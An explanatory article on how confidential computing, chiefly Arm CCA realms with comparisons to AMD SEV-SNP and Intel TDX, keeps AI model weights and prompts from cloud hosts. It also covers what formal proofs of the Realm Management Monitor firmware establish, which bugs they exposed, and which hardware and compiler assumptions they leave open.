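# What confidential computing leaves exposed when a cloud runs an AI model

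## What does confidential computing hide when a cloud runs a model?

Confidential computing is a group of processor features that let a customer run software on someone else's computer while keeping the computer's owner from reading it. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks. Data in use is harder to protect because an ordinary program can only calculate with readable numbers, which stay in memory while it runs. Cryptographic methods can calculate on encrypted numbers, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) reports that they are 100 to 10,000 times slower, which is too slow for a chatbot with billions of parameters. Confidential computing leaves the numbers readable to the customer's program and uses hardware to block everyone else from reading them.

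When a cloud runs an AI model, the company that trained the model wants to keep its weights (the numbers it learned in training) secret, and the people who use it want to keep their prompts private. Forough and colleagues point out that on an ordinary cloud server, a provider with control of the machine can read both, whatever precautions the application takes. Arm, the British company whose processor designs many cloud servers now use, describes its version of confidential computing as a move from providers who will not look at customer data to providers who cannot. Whether a provider really cannot see the data depends on how it tries to reach it.

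### Why a cloud operator can normally read everything

A cloud provider uses a program called a hypervisor to divide each physical computer into virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, which behaves as if it had the hardware to itself. The hypervisor and the provider's own operating system make up the host, which gives each virtual machine memory and processor time.

Memory is a long row of bytes, each numbered with an address. A program in a virtual machine never uses these physical addresses directly. The processor translates every address the program uses in two stages, using lookup tables called page tables. The customer's operating system writes the stage 1 tables, which turn the program's address into what the virtual machine treats as a physical address. The hypervisor writes the stage 2 tables, which turn that into a real position in the memory chips.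 A virtual machine cannot reach a page of memory that is missing from its stage 2 tables, which keeps customers out of each other's data.

The stage 2 tables do not keep the hypervisor out of a virtual machine. *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains that the hypervisor has full control of these tables. It can read a customer's page by putting the page's real address into its own tables. It also normally saves a paused virtual machine's registers, the small stores inside the processor that hold the numbers in use. Arm's architecture also includes debug registers designed to let a hypervisor look into a virtual machine.

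Hypervisors can read a virtual machine's memory by design. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces two decades of security tools that depend on this access, in which a trusted hypervisor reads the memory from outside to find malicious code that has hidden itself from the operating system inside. *Arm CCA Security Model 1.0* (Arm, 2021) notes that hypervisors protect the hosting environment from applications but not applications from the hosting environment.

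A hypervisor has to assign memory pages to customers and take them back, but it doesn't need to read what the pages contain. Conventional processors let it do both, and confidential computing removes its ability to read the pages. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine, or a realm in Arm's terminology. The host still chooses a realm's pages, controls when it runs, and can stop it or reclaim its memory at any time.

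Li and colleagues define two guarantees for the realm. Confidentiality means that neither the host nor another realm can observe any change the realm makes to its private data. Integrity means that the realm never observes a change to that data which it did not make itself. They do not guarantee availability, so a host can always switch a realm off. This seems a reasonable trade-off for a model's owner, who would lose some business if the provider switched the realm off but could not get the weights back once the provider had copied them.

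### One request through an inference server

Suppose a company rents a confidential virtual machine to run a language model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 2 bytes. The weights take up 140 GB. Arm assigns memory in 4 KB units called granules, so one granule holds 2,048 weights and the model fills about 34 million granules.

The company keeps the weights encrypted in cloud storage, where the host can copy the file but can't use it. When the virtual machine starts, it sends the company a signed statement of what software it is running (attestation), and the company releases the decryption key. The host, which handles disk and network traffic, passes the encrypted file to the virtual machine through memory they share. The virtual machine then copies the file into private memory and decrypts it there, so the weights are now in readable form inside the provider's building.

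A model of this size runs on graphics processors (GPUs), so the virtual machine has to send the weights from the processor's memory to the GPUs. For its Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA describes a "bounce buffer", a staging area that holds encrypted data as it moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, a survey by Wang and Oswald (2024), lists 80 GB of memory for the H100, a Hopper GPU. The example model therefore needs at least two H100s, and its intermediate results have to travel between them.

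When a user sends a prompt, the host passes it in encrypted form to the virtual machine, which decrypts it, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and sends these to the GPUs. At each layer, the model computes activations, the intermediate numbers that represent the user's text at that point in the calculation. It can discard most of them within moments, but it keeps two sets for every token, called keys and values, in the KV cache because it will need them again for each later token.

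Its size is easy to work out. Assume that the model has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and that each head stores a key of 128 numbers and a value of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes a number:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB per token.

That is 80 granules for a single token. A conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up about 3.3 GB, far more than the text it came from. The cache is also a record of the conversation. Someone with both the cache and the weights could run guesses at the text through the model and check which ones produced the same numbers, so a leaked cache is close to a leaked prompt. The cache doesn't always stay on the GPU, either. NVIDIA's datasheet for its Vera server processor lists moving KV caches to the processor's memory as one use of its fast link to the GPU, and the host allocates that memory.

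Finally, the model produces its reply token by token, and the virtual machine encrypts the reply and sends it back through the host. If everything works, the host has handled the weights, the prompt and the reply only in encrypted form. It can still measure how much data passed and when.

### Arm's four worlds

Arm processors already had a protected area, called TrustZone, which splits the machine into a normal world and a secure world. It did not suit the cloud. Linaro, an organisation that develops software for Arm processors, explains that the secure world is a single fixed domain that usually belongs to the platform vendor, and that it cannot serve many customers who distrust each other and the host. The Arm Confidential Compute Architecture (Arm CCA) adds a realm world and a root world. The host and ordinary virtual machines run in the normal world, the vendor's security services in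 the secure world, and all realms in the realm world. The root world contains only the root monitor, firmware that switches the processor between worlds.

Privilege and world are separate matters. Each of the normal, secure and realm worlds has its own levels for applications, operating systems and hypervisors, and a hypervisor in the normal world has no rights over the humblest application in a realm. Li and colleagues give the rules for who can reach whose memory:

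| Software running in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world | yes | no | no | no |
| Secure world | yes | yes | no | no |
| Realm world | yes | no | yes | no |
| Root world | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The hardware enforces these rules with the granule protection table, which records the world that owns each granule of physical memory. The processor checks the table on every access, after translating the address, and raises a fault if the access breaks the rules. Arm requires the same check when a device reads or writes memory directly. Only the root monitor can change an entry. A host can still put any address in its own page tables, including the real address of a granule that holds model weights, but the read will fail even though the address translates successfully.

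The granule protection table doesn't separate one customer's realm from another's, because it records only that a granule belongs to the realm world, which all realms share. A second piece of firmware, the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), keeps realms apart. It runs at the hypervisor's level inside the realm world and takes over the realms' stage 2 tables from the host. When the inference server reads a weight, the processor first uses the stage 1 tables that the realm's operating system wrote, then the stage 2 tables that the RMM wrote, and then checks the granule protection table, which the host didn't write either.

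Yet the host decides which granules the realm gets. It does so by request:

1. The host asks for a granule to move to the realm world. The root monitor receives the call and switches the processor to the RMM.
2. The RMM looks in its own records to see that nobody has already handed over this granule, and asks the root monitor to make the change.
3. The root monitor checks that the granule now belongs to the normal world and updates the granule protection table.
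4. The host asks the RMM to place the granule at a particular address in a particular realm.

*Enabling Realms with the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, a later article by Li, Li and colleagues, describes how the RMM fills a granule with zeros before returning it to the host. A host that reclaims the memory holding 140 GB of weights therefore receives only zeros. If the realm then tries to use a missing page, it stops running. The host cannot secretly substitute a different page, because the RMM will not fill a private address that once had memory behind it unless the realm agrees. Without that rule, a host could replace part of a model and let the model keep running.

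To receive prompts, a realm also needs some memory that the host can read. The RMM therefore divides the realm's addresses into a protected range, which it backs only with realm memory, and the rest, where the host may put shared buffers. Software in the realm can tell from the address alone whether memory is protected. But the hardware does not stop a server in the realm from writing a decrypted prompt into a shared buffer, where the host can read it.

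Li and colleagues considered having Arm's hardware record exactly who owns each page. They argued against it because it would need a lot of information per page, slow address translation, and require either complicated new instructions or another layer of privileged software. They chose a simple hardware check with firmware on top, so a mistake in the RMM can undo the whole guarantee. They say the RMM can be orders of magnitude smaller than a hypervisor, because it leaves scheduling, allocation and device handling to the host, and that code this small could feasibly be proved correct mathematically.

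### How AMD and Intel get to the same place

Wang and Oswald group Arm CCA with AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX as designs that protect a whole virtual machine. Intel's older SGX protects part of a program, so a developer has to split the application into trusted and untrusted parts to use it. That is awkward for a model server, which depends on drivers, libraries and an operating system. A confidential virtual machine can run the server and all of that software without major changes.

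The current version of AMD's technology, SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), lets the hypervisor control the stage 2 tables, but the hardware checks the results against a reverse map table. This table records which virtual machine owns each page and the page's address in that machine. The check fails if the hypervisor tries to write to the page or move it to another address in the virtual machine. If the hypervisor reads the page, it gets encrypted data, because the memory controller encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. A security processor on the same chip manages the keys.

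Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) is closer to Arm's arrangement. The TDX module, which is software signed by Intel, runs in its own processor mode and controls the stage 2 tables for private memory. The hypervisor keeps control of the tables for shared memory and must call the module for anything else. Qu and colleagues compare the module's role to that of the RMM. TDX also encrypts each confidential virtual machine's memory with a separate key.

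Access checks stop software and devices that go through the processor's own memory system, but they can't stop someone from removing a memory module and reading it on another machine. Memory encryption protects against this. Qu and colleagues explain that the hardware encrypts a realm's data as it leaves the processor's caches, so the module contains only ciphertext. But encryption alone would not keep out a hypervisor if the processor decrypted data for any software that read it. A cloud provider can therefore truthfully advertise encrypted memory on a server where the host can read every virtual machine. Encryption alone also doesn't guarantee freshness, which means that a read returns the latest value written and not an old one that somebody has put back.

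### Who might be attacking

How much protection the owner of a model gets depends on the attacker. Five kinds matter here.

- Hostile host software is the provider's hypervisor or operating system, whether a dishonest insider controls it or an outsider has broken in. It allocates the memory, interrupts the virtual machine at will, and carries all its traffic.
- A hostile device is a network card, disk controller or GPU that reads memory directly, without any instruction from the processor.
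- Another tenant is a customer on the same physical machine, perhaps with a confidential virtual machine of their own.
- Hostile boot firmware is code that sets up the machine before the customer's software starts, or goes on running underneath it.
- A person with physical access can open the server and remove the memory modules or attach something to them.

One organisation can have several of these roles. A data centre operator runs the host, buys the devices, installs much of the firmware and employs the technicians, and it could also rent a virtual machine on its own server.

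Li and colleagues design realms to protect against a compromised host, devices under its control and other tenants. They exclude attackers with physical access, and they leave side channels, where information escapes through timing and similar effects, to other defences. A realm must also trust some firmware. Arm treats the root monitor, the RMM and all hardware that could affect the guarantee as trusted. This includes the first boot code, debugging interfaces and small auxiliary processors, such as the power controller, that run their own firmware.

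Isolation also doesn't stop an intruder who gets into the virtual machine itself, such as through a flaw in the web server or a poisoned software library. It may even help the intruder. Qu and colleagues observe that the barrier that shuts out the cloud operator also shuts out the tools that would have detected a break-in, so the intruder can send the weights out over the network unnoticed. To address this, they put an inspection tool inside the RMM. The tool found a well-known piece of hidden malware in their tests, but it adds code to a component that is meant to stay small.

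### Whether anyone can use a realm yet

Bilgin and Stemen (2025), in *Announcing Cobalt 200*, reported in November 2025 that Microsoft's new Arm-based server processor implements Arm CCA and that the first production servers were live in its data centres. Qu and colleagues' statement in August 2026 that no commercial hardware with Arm CCA was available was therefore out of date, at least for the chips. A year after the Microsoft announcement, Nori (2026), in *How Arm Neoverse CSS-based Microsoft Cobalt 200 virtual machines accelerate cloud*, reported that Cobalt 200 virtual machines had become available to customers.

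A customer who rents a machine with such a processor may not be able to start a realm on it. Microsoft's preview announcement, *New Azure Cobalt 200 VMs deliver 50% performance improvement*, lists memory encryption by default as the security feature and doesn't mention realms or confidential virtual machines. Nori's article is about speed. Microsoft may well add them, but as of early December 2026 it is unclear whether customers can get either on Cobalt 200. Microsoft does sell its DCasv6 and ECasv6 machines as confidential virtual machines, but those use AMD processors.

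NVIDIA is at a similar stage with Vera. Its June 2026 datasheet, still marked preliminary, lists confidential computing as a feature but doesn't name Arm CCA. The link is clearer in NVIDIA's *Platform Software Patches and Configurations Addendum*, which lists changes Vera needs that standard Linux does not yet include. More than forty of them concern Arm CCA, including the basic commands for creating and running a realm. According to Arm, Fujitsu is also building Arm CCA into Monaka, its next server processor.

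A recent Arm processor may not support realms, because the hardware for them is an optional part of the architecture. NVIDIA's earlier Grace processor lacks it because, according to a reply in the forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, NVIDIA fixed the design before Arm had finished the specification. A core that has the hardware may still need a signal to turn the feature on. In *Enabling CCA on NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor with Neoverse-V3AE CPU*, a developer with a suitable board asks how to set this hardware signal, having found no instructions.

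Researchers have mostly had to work without hardware that supports realms. Both Li and colleagues and Qu and colleagues ran their realms on Arm's software simulators, which reproduce what the processor does but not how long it takes. To measure speed, Li and colleagues moved their firmware to an older Arm board with no granule protection table, where they could imitate a realm's performance overhead but not its security.

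## What has been proved about realms?

A single mistake in the RMM could expose every realm on a machine, so Li and colleagues wrote a mathematical proof that the firmware keeps realms private. They checked it with Coq, a proof assistant, which is a program that reads an argument written in a formal language and rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. A proof of this kind covers every request a host could make, in any order and on any number of processors, while testing tries only some of them.

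The 2022 proof concerns an early prototype. Arm has since checked its specification and its code by other methods, and in March 2026 researchers at Columbia University published proofs about firmware released by Arm's open-source project. These results cover different code and different properties, which matters to anyone planning to trust a realm with a model's weights.

### Comparing the real machine with an ideal one

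Li and colleagues define security by comparing two systems. In the real system, the host, the RMM and all the realms share the same memory chips and processor registers, and the firmware has to keep them apart. In the ideal system, each realm has memory that nothing else can reach, and each of its virtual processors has its own registers. A host on the ideal system can't read a realm's weights because it has no address for them.

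The theorem is that the real system simulates the ideal one, which means that whatever the host, the RMM or a realm does, it reads the same data on both systems. If a host could read a secret weight on the real system, the theorem would be false, because the host could not have obtained that weight from the ideal system.

To put this a little more formally, let s be the complete state of the real machine and t the state of the ideal one. Write R(s, t) when the two states match, in a sense that the proof defines for each piece of memory and each register. The proof then has to establish two things:

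1. R(s₀, t₀) holds, where s₀ and t₀ are the states when the machines start.
2. If R(s, t) holds, and the same action turns s into s′ and t into t′, then R(s′, t′) holds and every read in that action returns the same data on both machines.

By induction, the machines still match after any number of actions, even if the host chose all of its own to cause trouble.

### Why the host's right to reclaim memory complicates the proof

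The previous section's definitions of confidentiality and integrity closely match this comparison. Integrity means only that the realm never observes a change it didn't make. This definition deliberately allows a host to destroy a realm's data, as long as any read by the realm either returns what the realm last stored or fails.

Many earlier proofs about secure systems used a stricter property, noninterference, which requires that one party's actions make no difference to what another party sees. Suppose a model server in a realm is about to read its next 2,048 weights, and the host takes back the granule that holds them. The server stops, whereas it would have read the weights if the host had left the realm alone. This violates noninterference, even though nobody has read or altered a weight.

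Arm could have avoided the problem by letting a realm refuse to give up memory. But a customer could then hold on to part of a shared server indefinitely, and cloud providers probably wouldn't accept that. Li and colleagues kept the host's right to reclaim memory and changed the property they proved.

A realm also has to communicate. A server that never let any information out would be perfectly confidential and useless. The ideal model therefore includes six rules for what may cross the boundary:

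| What the realm does | What may cross |
|---|---|
| Reads a private page that has starting content | The content comes in from a buffer that the host filled before the realm started. It comes in once per granule, and nobody can change the buffer after the start. |
| Uses an address outside its protected range | The access goes directly to memory that the host can also use. |
| Stops for any reason and passes control to the RMM | The contents of several system registers go out. Outside values can replace them, along with some timer registers. |
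| Uses a system register that software emulates | One general-purpose register can receive a value from outside. |
| Calls the hypervisor | The contents of seven general-purpose registers go out, and the answer comes back in them. |
| Calls the RMM | Four general-purpose registers do the same job. |

No rule lets the host choose a private page and fetch it. The weights can leave the realm only if software inside it writes them to shared memory or to the registers it uses for calls.

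The second route can carry 56 bytes per call, or 28 weights, in seven registers of 8 bytes each. Li and colleagues measured about 1.9 microseconds for a call to the hypervisor and back on their older Arm board. At that rate, a malicious program inside the realm could send out all 140 GB of the example model in under 80 minutes without using shared memory. The theorem permits this because the realm would be giving away its own data.

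### What happens to one granule of weights

The host chooses the physical address, p, of a granule of the server's memory that will hold 2,048 weights. The RMM keeps its own record of what each granule is used for, and much of the proof shows that this record, the page tables and the granule protection table always agree. A statement like this, which remains true after every action, is called an invariant.

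The host first delegates p to the realm world. Li and colleagues prove that the granule protection table labels every delegated granule as realm memory, so the hardware blocks the host from reading p from then on. The RMM also keeps a delegated granule filled with zeros until it is used, so the host cannot leave anything there for the realm to find.

Next the host sends the RMM a request to assign p to the company's realm as a data granule. The RMM does so only if its record lists p as delegated and unused, and it then changes the entry to "data". If the host later tries to assign p to a realm of its own on the same server, the request fails because p is no longer unused.

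The RMM then maps p by entering it in the realm's stage 2 tables at some address a in the protected range. An invariant prevents the host from tricking the server into writing its decrypted weights to memory the host can read: protected addresses lead only to data granules, and addresses outside the protected range lead only to normal memory. The RMM also fills only empty entries, so the host cannot point a at another page while p is still there.

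The realm now runs and decrypts its weights into p. Whenever the host interrupts it, the registers may contain intermediate results of a calculation. The RMM saves those registers in realm memory and restores them later. The proof shows that the realm gets the same values back, except in the registers covered by the disclosure rules. It also shows that the RMM doesn't read the contents of data granules while managing them.

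When the host takes back its memory, the RMM removes p from the stage 2 tables and clears any cached copy of the translation. The proof has a separate condition for clearing the cached copy. Address a then stays empty unless the realm accepts a new page there, so the host can't swap in different weights.

The RMM overwrites p with zeros, marks it as delegated and unused again, and only then lets the host take it back. A host that tries to skip the wipe gets an error, because the RMM does not return a granule that is still in use.

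### One page, one address

The ideal machine has no physical address p. It stores the same weights under the name of the realm, r, and the address a that the realm uses. The proof therefore needs a reliable way to get from one to the other:

If the stage 2 tables of realm r send a to p, then owner(p) = (r, a) and real[p] = ideal[r, a].

Here real[p] is the content of the physical page, and ideal[r, a] is the content of the corresponding private page on the ideal machine. Because owner(p) has only one value, a data granule can belong to only one realm, at only one address.

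If two realms could reach p, a write by one would change what the other read. On the ideal machine the second realm's page would stay the same, so the two machines would no longer match. They would also fail to match if a single realm could reach p at two addresses. If a model server kept weights from layer 5 at one address and weights from layer 40 at the other, loading layer 40 would overwrite layer 5, changing the data at an address the server had not written to.

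One part of R covers data granules. Li and colleagues treat the registers separately, because the correct value may be in the processor or in the RMM's saved copy, depending on whether the realm is running. Everything else, including page tables and shared memory, must be identical on the two machines.

### From the theorem to the code

A theorem about an abstract RMM would be of little use if the actual firmware behaved differently, so Li and colleagues first proved that the code does what a detailed specification describes, and then that the specification simulates the ideal machine. They built the first part in layers, each describing the firmware in less detail than the one below. The layers number 45 in all, from a model of an Arm processor at the bottom to the ideal system at the top.

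The prototype RMM had about 3,500 lines of code, 300 in assembly language and the rest in C. The runtime parts of the root monitor added 800 lines, including the 100 lines of C that update the granule protection table. Proving this code correct took 20,600 lines of Coq, about five for every line of firmware. The proof leaves out some start-up code and the cryptographic library used for attestation.

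One advantage of the method is that a sceptical reader has to check little of the Coq. If the 1,100-line top-level specification had a security hole, the comparison with the ideal machine would fail. No further proof would catch a mistake in the ideal model, so a person has to read it and decide whether it describes the right kind of privacy, but it is only about 200 lines long. It also helps that the RMM does so little. *Elevating Security with Arm CCA* points out that Arm's version doesn't even include a memory allocator.

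The page tables were the hardest part. A realm's stage 2 tables form a four-level tree, and several processors may need to change it at once. To reach an entry at the bottom, the RMM locks the top table, then finds and locks the next one before unlocking the top. It repeats this down the tree, a technique called hand-over-hand locking. Other processors can meanwhile work on other branches, which helps when a realm has 34 million granules of weights.

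It also means that the steps of different processors can mix in an enormous number of ways. Li and colleagues used nine layers to show that they could reorder these steps in the proof without changing the outcome, so that a complete walk down the tree counts as one indivisible action. Once they could treat every page table operation this way, they could prove fairly easily that no two entries ever use the same granule.

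### The mistakes that the proof exposed

The prototype was not secure at first. When it returned control to the host, neither the RMM nor the root monitor cleared a group of registers that programs use for temporary values. Because the RMM handles the saved registers of realms, the uncleared registers could have exposed some of a realm's private data to the host.

A conventional proof about the C code could easily miss this, because the compiler chooses which registers a program uses and the C code doesn't show them. Li and colleagues therefore marked a register as unknown whenever Arm's calling rules don't specify what it contains after a C function returns. They then required that no register be unknown when the firmware returns to the host, and the prototype failed this check.

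Another bug broke the one-to-one mapping by letting the host create two data granules for the same realm address. The host could then have the RMM unmap one and map the other in its place, so a server might read one set of weights and later read a different set at the same address. No data would have leaked, but the realm's memory would have changed without the realm writing to it. The command list in Arm's 2024 slides, *Verification of the Realm Management Monitor ABI*, no longer has a separate command for mapping private memory, which seems to leave less room for this kind of mistake.

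A third problem arose because Arm processors, to run faster, may let other processors see two writes in the opposite order from the program's. The RMM keeps a list of each realm's virtual processors and a counter of how many remain. When it destroyed a virtual processor, it was supposed to clear the list entry and then lower the counter. If another processor saw the counter reach zero before it saw the entry cleared, it could reuse the list while an old entry was still in it. The fix was to force the two writes into order.

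The prototype also failed to recheck a shared page when a realm stopped running. The host and the RMM use this page to exchange information, and another processor could have moved it to the realm world in the meantime. The RMM's next access would then cause a hardware fault, which could crash the RMM or do something worse, depending on how the RMM handled it. The prototype had more ordinary errors too, such as bad boundary checks and code that released locks it did not hold.

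Arm's developers confirmed the findings and used them to improve the firmware. The register leak and the duplicate page would have broken the two guarantees realms exist to provide, even though specialists wrote the code with security as its main purpose. This is a good reason to prove such firmware correct, and to be careful about any version that nobody has proved.

### Arm's own checks

Li and colleagues later reported that the firmware had become open source and was still changing, which makes a proof done by hand hard to keep up to date. Arm verified the RMM while engineers were still developing it. Fox, Stockwell and colleagues (2023) describe this work in *A Verification Methodology for the Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture*. They combined theorem proving, automatic checking of the code, and tests designed to find errors when several processors act at once. They applied these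 methods to both the specification and a prototype, and Arm's product teams adopted them.

According to Arm's slides, its engineers translated the specification by hand into the language of HOL4, another proof assistant, and proved an ownership invariant for it. Part of the invariant is that a data granule appears only once in a realm's protected range and only its owner can reach it, which is close to the one-to-one mapping of the 2022 proof. The engineers also built a version of the specification that HOL4 can run, and used it to take a realm from creation to destruction. This helps catch commands that are impossible to carry out or are missing a condition.

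The HOL4 proof is about the specification, so Arm uses another tool, CBMC, to check whether the C code follows it. *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) shows how this works for the command that delegates a granule. According to the specification, the command must return an error if the address isn't the start of a granule, if the granule is of a kind that can't be delegated, or if the granule isn't currently unused normal memory. Otherwise, the command must mark the granule as delegated and assign it to the realm world.

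Arm's software turns these conditions into a small test program. The program leaves the inputs and the state of the machine unspecified, runs the command, and checks the result against the conditions. CBMC converts the program into a logical formula and searches for values that would break a condition. One run can therefore cover far more cases than an ordinary test, but it checks only a single command, not what an attacker could achieve with a long series of them.

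Wu and colleagues, who include Arm engineers, repeated the exercise with a different checker, ESBMC. On eight commands, it reproduced the failures CBMC reported and found 23 more. Sixteen of the new failures were in the command that destroys a realm, at least four in the one that destroys a data granule, and three in the one that activates a realm. Neither tool found a problem with delegating a granule.

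Each of these 23 violations is a failed check, which may come from an error in the code, the test program or the checker, so they are not all known security holes. The researchers had confirmed a problem only in the command for destroying a realm, where the code converted a memory address into an ordinary number in a way that C does not define. Arm had already written a fix. The researchers had not worked through the other violations because each report describes hundreds or thousands of machine states. The confirmed case also revealed an error in CBMC, which had wrongly passed the code, so a clean result from one checker is weaker evidence than it appears.

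Arm's slides describe the C code as verified. But according to *CBMC*, a page in the documentation for TF-RMM, the open-source version of the RMM, only some commands have a test program, and the CBMC tool still reports errors for some of those. The specification is also growing. The HOL4 model covers 22 commands that a host can send, while the slides list 19 new commands for attaching devices to realms and 9 for dividing a realm into isolated parts. In 2024 the published specification was version 1.0, but many chip makers were aiming for version 1.1, which was still at an early stage.

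### Proofs about released firmware

In *Highly Automated Verification of Security Properties for Unmodified System Software*, Yang, Qiang and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of keeping proofs up to date with the firmware. Several of them had worked on the 2022 proof. Their tool, Spoq2, translates the firmware's unmodified source code into Coq. A person then writes down the security properties, and an automatic solver, Z3, tries to prove that no path through the code can violate them.

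To check confidentiality, the tool compares two imaginary runs of the firmware that start with the same public data but different secrets inside a realm, such as two different models. After each call to the firmware, the public data in the two runs must still match. If it doesn't, something about the secret has leaked. To check integrity, the tool compares two runs that start with the same private data in the realm but possibly different public data. After each call, the private data must still match.

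This looks like the noninterference that failed earlier, but it can require less to match between the two runs. In a small example, Yang and colleagues compare a page's contents only while both runs still mark it as secure. If the host reclaims the page in one run, its contents are no longer compared, so reclaiming memory does not count as a violation.

Spoq2 checked version 0.3.0 of TF-RMM and the runtime part of version 2.13 of Trusted Firmware-A (TF-A), which contains the root monitor. The proofs do not cover the same ground:

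| | Prototype, 2022 | TF-RMM v0.3.0 | TF-A v2.13, runtime part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 4,300 | 5,500 | 10,000 |
| Commands or services | 19 | 32 | 24 |
| Realm memory stays confidential | proved | proved | not covered |
| Realm registers stay confidential | proved | proved | proved |
| Realm data keeps its integrity | proved | proved | not covered |
| Code matches a separate specification | proved | not covered | not covered |

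For TF-RMM, Yang and colleagues first proved eight simpler properties and then used them to prove confidentiality and integrity. For example, unused pages in the realm world contain only zeros, and every page that a realm has mapped is marked as data. Each realm's page tables and saved registers are isolated from other realms. Similar invariants protected the granule of weights in the prototype, and they now apply to code that anyone can download.

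The result for TF-A is much narrower. It establishes that no service call reveals the contents of a realm's registers to the normal world, but it does not cover the realm's memory. This gap is important because the root monitor also updates the granule protection table. Li and colleagues proved those updates correct in the prototype, but Yang and colleagues report no equivalent proof for the released version. The proof about TF-RMM therefore still depends on TF-A labelling each granule correctly.

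They also left out the functions that reset the state of a realm's addresses, as earlier proofs had, because confidential virtual machines don't usually need them. These appear to include the exception that lets a realm agree to a new page at an address the host has emptied. Spoq2 also assumes that every processor sees writes to memory in the same order. Real Arm processors don't guarantee this, which is why the bug with the list and the counter arose. Yang and colleagues explain that extending their result to such hardware would require six more conditions.

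On an ordinary workstation with a 24-core processor, the TF-RMM proof took about 255 minutes to run and the TF-A proof about 84. People still had to write 2,000 lines for TF-RMM, mostly to describe the machine, compared with 10,300 for the comparable parts of the 2022 work. The security properties took up only 156 of the 2,000 lines, but they were the hardest part and took weeks to get right. A proof that runs in an afternoon could become a routine check before each release, whereas the 2022 method would have required someone to revise thousands of lines of argument by hand.

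Spoq2 found two previously unknown bugs in SeKVM, a Linux hypervisor, and Yang and colleagues report none in Arm's firmware. This doesn't establish what the 23 violations were, because Spoq2 doesn't check whether a command does what Arm's specification requires. It could miss a command that returns the wrong error code but leaks no secrets.

### Proofs for other processors

The closest work for AMD's processors deals with a different piece of software. In *VeriSMo*, Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024) built a security module for confidential virtual machines on SEV-SNP. It provides services that a virtual machine would normally get from the hypervisor, such as checking the integrity of code and managing secrets. They proved that the module behaves as specified, controls the flow of information, and preserves the virtual machine's confidentiality and integrity, even though the hypervisor can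 interrupt it at any moment. In the process, they found a confidentiality requirement that AMD had overlooked in its own module.

VeriSMo relies on AMD's hardware and firmware for the underlying isolation, and its proof does not show that these are correct. Li and colleagues noted in 2022 that AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX both depend on complex, unverified firmware and microcode (the instructions built into a processor).

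IBM has been working on a monitor called ACE, which would have a role similar to the RMM's, for RISC-V, an open processor design that any company can use. In slides published by the US standards agency NIST (2024), IBM's researchers said they were aiming for an open-source system with a formal proof, but the security proof was still under way.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has gone further in practice, also on Arm processors. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes the engine, a small program that runs beneath the company's hypervisor and keeps virtual machines apart from the hypervisor and from each other by controlling the stage 2 tables. Mulligan, who also worked on Arm's 2023 verification, reports about 260,000 lines of models and proofs. The proofs show that the engine follows its specification, keeps the state of each virtual machine confidential, and prevents operations on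 one virtual machine from altering another.

AWS both writes this program and runs the servers, so a customer who wants protection from AWS itself would still need an independent way to check that a server is running the code that AWS proved. The engine is already in commercial use and is always on for virtual machines that use AWS's Graviton5 processor, according to Chong and Dockins in *Nitro Isolation Engine*.

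## What does the proof take for granted?

Proofs about realms show that the firmware keeps realms private if the processor, the compiler and some unverified code behave in certain ways. Coq and Z3 can check the reasoning that follows from these assumptions, but people have to check whether the assumptions are true. If one of them is false, a host might read or change the weights even though the proof is valid.

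### How much a reader has to trust

Li and colleagues say that their proof requires trusting only the 200-line ideal machine. This is true of the comparison between that machine and the firmware's specification, but the bottom layer of the proof is a 1,400-line model of the processor that runs the firmware. If a real processor allowed an access that the model blocks, the host could read the weights even if every step in Coq were correct. A sceptical reader therefore has about 1,600 lines to check, eight times the number Li and colleagues give but less than a tenth of the whole proof.

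A person can judge the ideal machine by reading it, but the processor model describes physical chips, so somebody has to compare it with real ones. In 2022, no chips with realms existed, so nobody could make that comparison.

### When a processor departs from the model

At least one Arm processor has broken a rule that the proofs rely on. When the RMM takes a page away from a realm, every processor has to discard its cached translations of the address. Li and colleagues proved that the firmware always removes the page from the tables first, then runs a barrier instruction, and only then issues the command to discard. This only helps if the hardware follows Arm's rule that once a processor has issued the command and a further barrier has completed, no access through the old translation is still under way.

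*Advisory TFV-16 (CVE-2026-0995)* explains that on Arm's C1-Pro core, memory accesses by the SME unit, which speeds up matrix calculations, can remain outstanding after another processor has completed the sequence. The unit may then overwrite memory that already has a new owner. If the new owner were a model server, some of its weights could change even though the firmware had worked correctly. The fault affects revisions of the core before r1p2, and TF-A includes a workaround. The C1-Pro is designed for phones and other consumer devices, so this isn't evidence of the same fault in cloud servers.

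Yang and colleagues assume that every processor sees writes in the same order, which could hide a mistake in the firmware. Suppose the RMM fills a granule of weights with zeros and the root monitor then labels it as normal memory. In the model, a host that sees the new label must also see the zeros. On a real Arm processor, that can depend on a barrier between the two writes. A proof in this model would succeed even if a programmer had left out the barrier, and the host might then read weights that the RMM was supposed to have wiped.

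### From source code to machine code

Neither proof covers the machine code that the chip runs. Li and colleagues reasoned about C and assembly code and had no verified C compiler for Arm. They reduced the risk by assuming little about how the compiler uses registers. They also restricted the assembly instructions embedded in the C code so that GCC, a widely used compiler, could not put an input and an output in the same register by mistake. They still relied on the compiler to translate everything else correctly.

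Yang and colleagues start their proof from a form of the program a little closer to machine code. They use another compiler, Clang, to turn the C code into an intermediate form, then translate that into Coq with about 4,000 lines of their own C++. The proof doesn't cover the remaining steps to machine code. A mistake in any of these translations could leave the weights exposed in the installed program even though the verified version protects them.

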